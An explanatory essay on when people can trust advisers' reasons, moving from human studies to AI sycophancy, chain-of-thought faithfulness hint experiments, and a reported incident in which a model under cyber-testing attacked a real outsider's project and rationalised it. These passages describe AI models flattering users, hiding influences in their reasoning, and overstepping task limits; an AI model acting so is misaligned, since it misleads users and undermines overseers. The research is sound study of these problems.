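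A simple instruction can also help. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its score on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, it scored higher on trivia than under any other instruction they tried. So a model can be warm without getting worse at recalling facts. Getting it to disagree with people was harder. Even under the most successful instruction, it sided with the user on 89% of the questions that tested for this.

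### Sycophancy

Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them instead of answering accurately. It can arise without anyone wanting it, because developers often train models on human approval. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model until its answers get high scores from the second model.

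Suppose a user's question contains a mistake, and raters compare an answer that corrects it with one that politely agrees. Raters who notice the mistake prefer the correction, and the others prefer the agreeable answer. If 60% of raters miss the mistake, the agreeable answer wins 60% of the comparisons, and training makes answers like it more common. Some raters may also prefer a kind answer to a correct one even when they know which is correct, which Ibrahim and colleagues suggest as one possible cause of their results. They also mention the best-known case in a commercial product, in which OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic.

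Most tests of sycophancy use questions with a known answer, but people often ask chatbots about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

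If the forum's verdict is correct, a model's approval is only limited evidence that a user behaved well. Even if the models approved of everyone who was in the right, approval would be only about twice as common among people in the right (100%) as among people in the wrong (51%). Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that he had behaved well should raise it to 66% at most after a model approved of what he did. Criticism from the same model would be much stronger evidence that he had behaved badly, because the model would rarely criticize people who had done nothing wrong.

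### Whether people trust a flatterer more

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how such approval affects people. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which the forum had found them at fault, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat with a model that the researchers had set up either to take their side or not to.

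People trusted the flattering model more. In the live chat they rated both its competence and its integrity almost half a point higher on a seven-point scale, and they were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply from a model, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Participants often described flattering models as fair, honest or objective.

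Neither a friendly, human-like tone nor the supposed source of the reply changed these effects on people's judgement of their own conduct. Participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had, but it swayed both groups about equally. A user can therefore be wary of a chatbot and still come away with a better opinion of themselves.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism lowering people's trust rather than flattery raising it. Either way, participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, so training a model on such ratings would favour flattery.

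### Whether warmth shows care

Between people, a sympathetic manner can be a reason to trust. Kidder, in *Can the Relationship Between Empathy and Trust Explain Our Distrust in AI?*, gives the example of a friend who advises someone on her career. If he makes the effort to see the decision from her point of view, he shows that he understands what matters to her, which he would not show by offering platitudes. Kidder thinks that people distrust automated credit scores and parole decisions partly because they see no such effort behind them. Kidder also warns that confidence tricksters can signal empathy, and this warning applies to chatbots, which now produce sympathetic replies in great numbers.

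The argument against taking a model's warmth as evidence of care is that developers can train a model to sound warm. Frank thought that visible emotion was informative because people find it hard to fake. Ibrahim and colleagues made five models sound warmer by training them on a few thousand rewritten replies, and nothing in the procedure depended on whether the models cared about anyone. If developers can do this to any model, warmth will be about equally common in models that care and models that don't, so its likelihood ratio will be close to one.

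Training that gives an AI system a warm manner might also give it a real disposition to help. A nurse may have learned her reassuring manner at nursing school, and she is paid to use it, but she may also be reliably good to her patients because the school taught her to check doses and notice pain. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models has a similar aim. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways instead of listing rules, and Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to help people out of care for them, without flattery. If this kind of training works, the warm manner and the helpful conduct have the same source.

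The document describes what Anthropic hopes to achieve, and Anthropic does not assume it has succeeded. It asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The reply does show that a trained disposition can be real. A user could have good reason to rely on that disposition whether or not the model feels anything, although Baier might still call this reliance rather than trust.

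But manner alone does not show whether the disposition is there. The retrained models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment sounded kinder than the originals but gave sad people worse answers. Cases where pleasing the user and helping the user require different answers are more useful evidence. For example, someone who has told a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister could start a new conversation, describe the quarrel as she would, and see whether the chatbot now takes her side.

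## Asking a person for their reasons

Someone who feels no bond with an adviser can still ask for reasons. Imagine a man of 60 with torn knee cartilage asks a doctor he has just met why she advises against surgery. She answers that in trials, patients like him who did exercises had about as little pain two years later as those who had surgery, and that surgery carries a small risk of a blood clot.

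Her answer can help him in three ways. It gives him an argument to check, since he can look up the trials and consider whether they support her conclusion. It may reveal her motives, such as concern for his recovery or for her waiting list. It also commits her to a definite claim, which he can hold her to if it proves false. An answer can do one of these things well and another badly. For example, the trials may show what she says even if she mainly wants to shorten the waiting list.

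### Checking an argument

People have ways of protecting themselves from false information, whether the speaker is lying or mistaken. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) calls these epistemic vigilance and argues that trust depends on it. The paper compares this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide only because everyone is watching where the others are going, mostly without realizing it.

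Some psychologists think people are more gullible than this. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about what Hopi words mean, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Those the researchers distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed first and checked afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", they found no automatic belief.

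A listener can be vigilant about the source, by asking whether the speaker is competent and honest, or about the content, by asking whether the claim fits what he already believes. Suppose a doctor advises a patient against an operation, but the patient's neighbour had the same operation and was soon gardening again. The advice conflicts with what the patient believes, so he must either trust the doctor less or change his mind about the operation. Repeating the advice gives him nothing new to help him decide, but if she points out that many patients recover as quickly with exercises alone, he can see that his neighbour might have recovered anyway. He can accept this point even if he is still unsure whether to trust her.

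The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber believe that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging reasons with other people. On their argumentative theory, speakers need arguments to persuade wary listeners, who need to judge those arguments so that they change their minds only when they should. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look only for evidence that supports what one already thinks, is useful to someone arguing a case. Because the same bias is a handicap to someone thinking alone, it is hard to explain why it is so common on the more traditional view that reasoning evolved to help individuals reach true beliefs and good decisions.

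If the theory is right, people should be better at judging other people's arguments than at producing their own. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber said that people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons but much more demanding when they judge other people's.

### Arguments against confidence

A good argument might persuade people only because the person making it sounds sure. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, separated arguments from the speaker's confidence by printing the arguments on paper. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems. One was the well-known problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and students have to work out what the ball costs. The right answer is 5 cents. Many people answer 10 cents, but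 the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

After answering each problem, the students read an earlier participant's argument, with nothing to indicate how confident or clever that person was. In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and 18 of them switched. In 35 cases, a student with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one, and nobody switched.

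A larger experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading the argument for the right one, and nearly all of those could then explain why. The people who had been most confident in their wrong answer were about as likely to switch as the others.

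Trouche and colleagues also tested whether people accepted the argument only because it sounded clever. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which made "cannot be determined" the correct answer, and showed people the same argument for "yes". Only one of 26 people accepted it.

Confidence might matter more when people meet face to face. In a further experiment, groups of three to five students discussed the puzzle about Linda. In 11 of the groups analysed, someone had solved it alone before the discussion. Everyone in those groups adopted the right answer, although in four of them the person who had solved it was not the most confident member. A similar experiment with ten-year-olds had mixed results. On two arithmetic problems, a child with the right answer nearly always persuaded the others. On a third, about the profit from buying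 and selling stamps, only eight of the 13 groups that included a child with the right answer ended up choosing it, and the most confident children often prevailed.

The discussion itself seems to matter. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the surprising answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

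These experiments support the claim that people can judge arguments well, though not any particular account of how the ability evolved. They also used puzzles in which the listener already had every fact he needed, which the patient with the bad knee does not. He can see that the doctor's conclusion follows if the trials found what she says, but he may not be able to tell whether they were well run, or whether she has left out a trial that favoured surgery. Trouche and colleagues accept that arguments can mislead people who lack the necessary concepts. They discuss an earlier study in which 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after discussing it, perhaps because the arguments for the wrong answer were more sensible.

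### Taking responsibility for a claim

A patient who can't check what his doctor tells him may still have a reason to believe it, because she has told him. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, the philosopher Richard Moran (2005) argues that this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. On his assurance view, telling someone something means openly taking responsibility for its truth. The speaker offers the listener an assurance, and a listener who accepts it believes the speaker as well as the statement.

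Sperber and colleagues give the example of a woman with a seashell in her pocket. If she takes it out, her friend believes she has one because he can see it. If she only tells him about it, he believes her because she has committed herself to its being true. Similarly, the patient might learn something from the doctor's frown as she looks at his scan, but the frown is only evidence and doesn't commit her to anything. Once she tells him that he doesn't need the operation, he can complain if she had no grounds for saying so. If his wife asks how he knows, he can refer her to the doctor, who is now responsible for justifying the claim.

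Liars give assurances too. Moran answers this objection by saying that an assurance gives a good reason for belief only if the speaker has the knowledge and trustworthiness she presents herself as having. So the listener still needs some way to judge the speaker, for example by her record.

A commitment can still be useful as evidence, because it is riskier for people who are likely to be wrong. Suppose the patient asks the doctor to write her reason in his notes. A doctor who has read the trials loses nothing by agreeing, but one who is guessing risks a complaint and may decide to read the trials first. Her willingness to write it down is therefore some evidence that she isn't guessing, and asking her may also improve the advice. Neither effect is likely if nobody ever reads the notes.

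### Reasons as reports of causes

The patient may also want to know what actually led the doctor to her advice. The doctor could lie about this, or she may not know herself. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their own choices, and that they explain those choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them.

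In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the pair they thought was best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have influenced them, nearly all denied it, usually with a worried glance.

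In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then named a detergent, among other things. On average, the pairs doubled how often students gave related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students remembered the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said, for example, that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

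The best evidence that people were relying on general theories comes from an experiment in which the supposed cause had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the extract more moving. Students who read the description only afterwards gave much the same answer when predicting its effect. The first group seem to have had no better source of information about that effect than the second.

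Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some of these results had other explanations. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and people who named a different cause may have been right that it mattered more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the usual reading of the stocking study confuses the process of deciding with its causes. A shopper might know that she compared the stockings and chose one because it felt smoother, without knowing that its position had made it seem smoother.

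### Defending a choice one did not make

The shoppers were defending stockings they had chosen, but another study asked people to defend choices they had not made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. Each participant saw 15 pairs. On three of these, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

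Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The total was no more than 26% even when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Swaps between faces that looked quite different were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews suggested people hadn't noticed the swaps, rather than being afraid to say so.

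Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Independent raters found that the reasons people gave for a swapped photograph were as confident, detailed and emotional as those they gave for one they had chosen. Some of the reasons could not have been true. One participant picked a blonde woman, was handed the photograph of a dark-haired woman, and claimed to have chosen her for her dark hair. But a few people described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn, so some memory of the real choice had survived.

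The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched samples of jam and tea after people had chosen between them. People detected no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

These experiments show that people can give a false explanation as fluently as a true one, and that a listener can't reliably use the speaker's confidence or level of detail to tell which is which. They don't show how often ordinary explanations are false. In daily life, nobody secretly replaces the jam or face a person chose with another, and most people care less about which stranger's face is prettier than about whether to have an operation.

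### When people do know their reasons

More recent evidence suggests that people know their own reasons better than earlier studies indicated. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. Each option had nine features, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the participants' choices.

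The reports were often very accurate. Morris and colleagues found that the correlation between each participant's reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. In a survey of 147 decision scientists, the average prediction for homes was only 0.44. People were worse at reporting how they had combined the features, such as whether they had ignored all but one. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

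The researchers also showed each person's choices to an outside observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. If people explained themselves only by applying general theories, as Nisbett and Wilson thought, the observers should have done as well as the people who made the choices. The observers did worse, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seem to know something about their own choices that an onlooker doesn't.

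Differences between the studies help reconcile the two bodies of evidence. Morris and colleagues told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing and gave them a list of the features, while Nisbett and Wilson picked influences that they expected people to miss. The doctor can probably report fairly well how much weight she gave to the patient's age and to the risk of a clot. She may be much less aware that she would have advised differently if her last patient's surgery hadn't gone badly, or if she had seen this patient at nine in the morning. Asking her is a poor way for the patient to find out about influences like these.

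### Listeners who don't check

Even a good reason protects a listener only if he pays attention to it. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, describes an experiment in which an experimenter with either five or 20 pages to copy asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a university photocopier. The experimenter gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The last was empty because nobody uses a photocopier for anything else.

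| Size of request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| 20 pages | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

For the small favour, an empty reason worked as well as a real one. Langer and her colleagues thought that people were following a habit of agreeing to small requests that come with a reason, and that the word "because" was enough to trigger it. For the large favour, the empty reason had no effect. People who stood to lose several minutes apparently listened to the reason and realised it was empty. This fits Sperber and colleagues' account, in which vigilance takes effort and people use little of it when not much is at stake. Each cell of the top row had only about 15 people, so the percentages are rough.

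An operation is a very large request, so the patient will probably listen carefully. But "because yours isn't really a surgical knee" is much harder to recognize as empty than "because I have to make copies", even though both only restate the advice or the request. A listener needs some knowledge of the subject to notice an empty reason, and people usually ask experts for advice because they lack that knowledge.

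People also overestimate how well they understand explanations. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks, then to explain step by step how some of them work and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because people who tried to explain a lock found they couldn't. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films, which suggests that people aren't overconfident about everything. They may mistake a general sense of what a device does, or the ability to see its parts, for knowledge of how the parts work together.

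A patient who nods along to an account of how cartilage heals may overestimate how well he understands it. He can test himself by explaining it back to the doctor in his own words, and some doctors ask their patients to do this. Explaining can also test the doctor. If she has repeated the same advice for years, being asked to go through it step by step may show her that she no longer remembers what the trials found.

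### Why poor reports can still be good reasons

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber accept that people often misreport what caused their behaviour, but argue that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and to persuade others. Reasons can serve both purposes even when they misstate the causes.

Part of this reply is that other people can contest a reason wherever it came from. Suppose the doctor was really reacting to her last patient's bad experience, and thought of the trials only when the man asked. That doesn't change the trials' results, and he can still take her argument to a surgeon who prefers to operate. If the surgeon can't answer it, it is a good argument against the operation. This is a better test than listening for sincerity, since the choice-blindness experiments suggest that a sincere speaker can be wrong about her own reasons and sound just as convincing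 as one who is right.

A reason also binds the person who gives it. When the doctor tells the patient that exercises work as well as surgery for people like him, he learns what to expect from her in future. If his knee gets worse after six months of exercises, she should be ready to reconsider. If she recommends the operation to a similar patient the following week, somebody can ask her how the two patients differ. She may then have to act on her stated reason even if it had little to do with her original decision.

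The reply works less well against a speaker who chooses reasons selectively. A doctor whose clinic saves money by avoiding operations could mention only the trials that favour exercise, and everything she said would be true. The patient can check only the reasons she gives him. As a partial remedy, Sperber and colleagues suggest letting people with different views argue, as long as they all want the right answer. Each side then looks for evidence the other would rather not mention. A second opinion from a colleague at the same clinic is less useful, because people who already agree tend to become more certain when they talk, whether or not they are right.

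A speaker must also have something to lose. The doctor has a licence and a reputation to protect, and will see the same patient again in the spring. If a stranger in the waiting room had given the patient the same advice and mentioned the same trials, the argument would be just as easy to check, but the stranger would not have to answer for it later.

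## Asking an AI system for its reasons

The man with the torn cartilage could also ask a chatbot why he shouldn't have surgery. It would probably mention the same trials and the same risk of a blood clot, and it would answer follow-up questions for as long as he liked. He might be able to check its argument as easily as the doctor's. It is harder to know whether the reasons it gives are what produced the advice, and whether giving them commits the system to anything.

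### When the argument is enough

Some arguments can be checked with little regard to who made them. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails, whether the proof came from a professor, a teenager or a language model that made a thousand failed attempts first.

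Suppose that one in 100 of a model's proofs is valid, and that the kernel accepts every valid proof but only one invalid proof in a million. The odds that a proof is valid are 1 to 99 before the kernel checks it and about 10,000 to 1 after the kernel accepts it. A reader can therefore believe the accepted proof while having very little trust in the model.

Someone still has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. A programmer might ask a model for a program that sorts a list of names, with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, since an empty list has no names out of order. The programmer should also have asked for a proof that the output contains every name from the original list.

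Medical advice has no such checker. As with the doctor, the patient can look up the trials the chatbot mentions but may not find one it left out. He could open a new conversation and ask for the strongest case for surgery, which would give him something like the debate between opposing views that Sperber and colleagues recommend. But both cases would come from the same model, so the same mistake could affect both.

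Moral advice is even harder to check, because one value can support opposite decisions. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had a language model write replies to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a presentation for work. The model argued for each decision twice, once from care for others and once from personal achievement. One reply recommended the party because being there shows care for the friend, while another recommended staying at home because caring for her also means keeping up the friendship without taking on too much. The researchers kept only replies in which readers could usually identify both the recommendation and the value behind it.

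Such a reply may alert a reader to something she had overlooked. But if a model can produce an argument for either side this easily, the quality of the argument gives her little reason to think its conclusion is right.

### Chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. A model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the reasoning it writes down can affect its answer. In a long calculation, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, as people do on paper.

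An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the answer. A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than an explanation the model writes afterwards, but it isn't guaranteed to be. The text doesn't show the calculations inside the model that produce each word. A model may also settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that leads to it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

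Researchers can test how much the written steps matter by tampering with them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and looks at what happens to the rest of it. If the model still gets the right answer, it didn't depend on that step. The paper argues that how much the reasoning matters depends on the task's difficulty. This is unsurprising, since a model that has memorised the capital of Australia can name it without reasoning, but few could multiply two ten-digit numbers that way.

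### The hint experiments

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested faithfulness by giving models a hint and checking whether the models admitted using it. The logic resembles that of Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, in which the researchers knew of an influence that the shoppers didn't mention. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the method to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. It has four steps:

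1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it chooses C.
2. The model gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, B. For example, the hint may mention a Stanford professor who believes the answer is B.
3. If the model now chooses B, the hint probably caused the change, because the question is otherwise the same.
4. Another model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint.

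The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers where the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Young reports that the rate in the 2025 experiment was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further training taught models to exploit hints for a reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

The rates in Young's own experiment were higher. Across 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the 12 models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not clearly higher for larger models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference.

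The results also depended on the kind of hint and how they were measured. The table leaves out a hint that only reordered the options, because it changed few answers.

| What the hint suggested | Acknowledged, according to a model acting as judge | Acknowledged, according to a search for key phrases and then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
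| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most when the hint is an expert's opinion. The judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, whereas the search counted any mention of what the expert believed. If a model writes that the professor favours B, says it will work the problem out itself, and then gives a poor argument for B, its response passes the search but may fail with the judge.

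By the judge's standard, the models were least open about following an expert or their own earlier answer. Users can introduce such influences by accident. The man with the bad knee might mention that his brother-in-law, a physiotherapist, thinks he should have the operation. If the chatbot then recommends it, its reasoning may discuss only the cartilage and leave out the brother-in-law's opinion.

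### Reasoning that users don't see

Many users read only the final answer, which may omit parts of the chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". Of 10,506 hint-led responses, 55.4% had such words only in the reasoning, 32.4% in both the reasoning and the answer, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest faithfulness rate, mentioned the hint only in its reasoning 92.5% of the time.

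The word search may exaggerate the gap, because long reasoning gives more chances for an accidental match, especially with words as common as "source" and "pattern". The prompts also asked the models only to pick an answer, so a model that didn't mention the hint was not refusing to explain itself. Still, someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the evidence that the hints had any effect.

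The hints were artificial, since users rarely give a chatbot answers from a stolen key. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied an influence closer to everyday use, in which a model learns a user's opinions and adapts its answer to them. They gave 15 models questions on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. The model received it either in the user's message or through a tool, as when an assistant looks something up in the user's files.

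When their answers followed the user's views, all 15 models were less likely to record a decision to adapt them if the evidence of those views was indirect. They were also less likely to do so if the evidence came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

Some answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence, in which case the model's reasoning left out no influence. Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the model took no firm side without evidence of the user's views, and its answers matched those views only about half the time. But coincidence can't easily explain the gap between messages and tools, because the model received the same text both ways. An assistant that reads its user's email gets much of its information through tools, so its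 reasoning may be least informative when it has the most information about the user.

A model could also acknowledge every hint and still leave out other causes of its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that several processes inside a model may contribute to an answer while the written reasoning describes only one. Young notes an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can still help people spot dangerous behaviour without reporting every cause.

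### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare an AI system's explanation with the calculation it is supposed to describe. In 2025, a group of researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum at around 92. Another part worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

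The explanation correctly shows that the sum is 95, but it inaccurately describes how the model got that answer. The model was not necessarily lying. It had learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but it had learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal process gave the right answer. This training did not require the explanation to match the process.

The researchers also found a case in which the argument was unsound. They asked the model for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly, and told it that the user had got 4. The model worked backwards from that answer and wrote down 0.8 as the cosine, because multiplying 0.8 by 5 gives 4. On an easier problem that involved the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation it described. A reader who couldn't work out the cosine would have found it hard to tell the two cases apart.

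Tracing reveals only some of what happens inside a model, so the researchers may have missed other calculations. Because they chose these examples with a good idea of what they would find, the examples don't show how often models misdescribe their own calculations.

Language models do seem to have some self-knowledge. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. But a model might do this by recognising that a question is hard, which a well-informed observer could also do. Young leaves open whether the ability extends to identifying what influenced an answer.

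In a better test of introspection, Morris and colleagues found that people described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen the same choices. A model would pass an equivalent test if it explained its own behaviour better than another model that had seen the same behaviour. The explanation of 36 + 59 is no evidence of this ability, since any model that knew school arithmetic could have given it.

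### Whether a model acts on its reasons

The patient also learned from the doctor's reasons what to expect from her later. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it will do.

In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with the model's usual safeguards against such use switched off. In the most serious case, the model went beyond its task and tried to attack a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside its task that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

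Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation without internet access. They started at the point where the model was about to attack, using its summary of its work so far. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target and the limits of its task.

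With more of this information, the model more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With about four additions, it said so more than half the time. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added instructions not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have done better partly because it suspected that its conduct was being tested. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models.

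The researchers asked their questions in one copy of the situation and let the attack continue in another. The copy that attacked had never said that attacking was wrong, so the model did not exactly break its word. People regularly infer from someone's answer how that person will later act, but here that inference failed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to test this.

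While attacking, the model often wrote that the target was simulated, and many of the reasons it gave were bad. Once, it found a file meant for AI coding tools in the target's project and inferred that the target was an AI. Human programmers use such tools too, so the file was not evidence of this. When the researchers asked several models whether the target was real, all the clearly invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that it was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

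Motivated reasoning makes a model harder to monitor, because someone who reads its chain of thought may accept the excuse it gives. Yet Järviniemi and colleagues also write that they needed the chain of thought to understand the incident. A bad excuse can be informative to a reader who knows the facts and has time to check them, but a user who lets an assistant work unattended for an afternoon may lack both the knowledge and the time.

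The evidence comes only from hacking exercises, so it doesn't show how often models act against their stated judgement in ordinary work. The behaviour also varied widely between models. In 100 other simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and none for Opus 5.5. Newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested.

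A user can try to hold a chatbot to a claim within a single conversation. But if the man objects that his neighbour's operation went well, and the chatbot drops its point about the trials without any new evidence about them, the claim was never much of a commitment. Research on sycophancy suggests that many models give way like this. A chatbot also has no medical licence to lose. The company that sells it can lose customers or a lawsuit, so a written guarantee from the company may be worth more to the man than any assurance from the chatbot.

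### How explanations affect users

An explanation can persuade people even if it is wrong. Park and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answers whether or not the answers were correct.

Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 questions right, and explanations lead a user to accept ten more of its answers, eight of them right and two wrong. He does better overall if he would have got fewer than eight of those ten right on his own. But the explanations haven't helped him tell right answers from wrong ones. He could have got the same benefit from a note advising him to trust the system a little more.

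Bad arguments persuaded hardly any readers in Trouche and colleagues' experiments, but those readers had every fact they needed. People tend to ask an AI system about things they don't know, so they can't easily see what is wrong with a fluent argument. The hint experiments show how such arguments can arise without any plan to deceive. A model follows a hint to the wrong answer and writes a justification for it. The reader never learns about the hint, though knowing about it might have made her suspicious.

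Agreeing with an AI system's judgement can also make people scrutinise its reasoning less, according to earlier research cited by Park and colleagues. The same paper cites a study by Krügel and colleagues (2023) in which ChatGPT's moral advice influenced users' judgement even though the advice was inconsistent.

Park and colleagues wanted to know whether people care more about an adviser's decision or its reasons. They recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain and measured their values with a questionnaire. The participants then read eight dilemmas, including the one about the birthday party, each with replies from three AI advisers. For each dilemma, they chose the adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision.

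| What the adviser shared with the participant | Share of choices |
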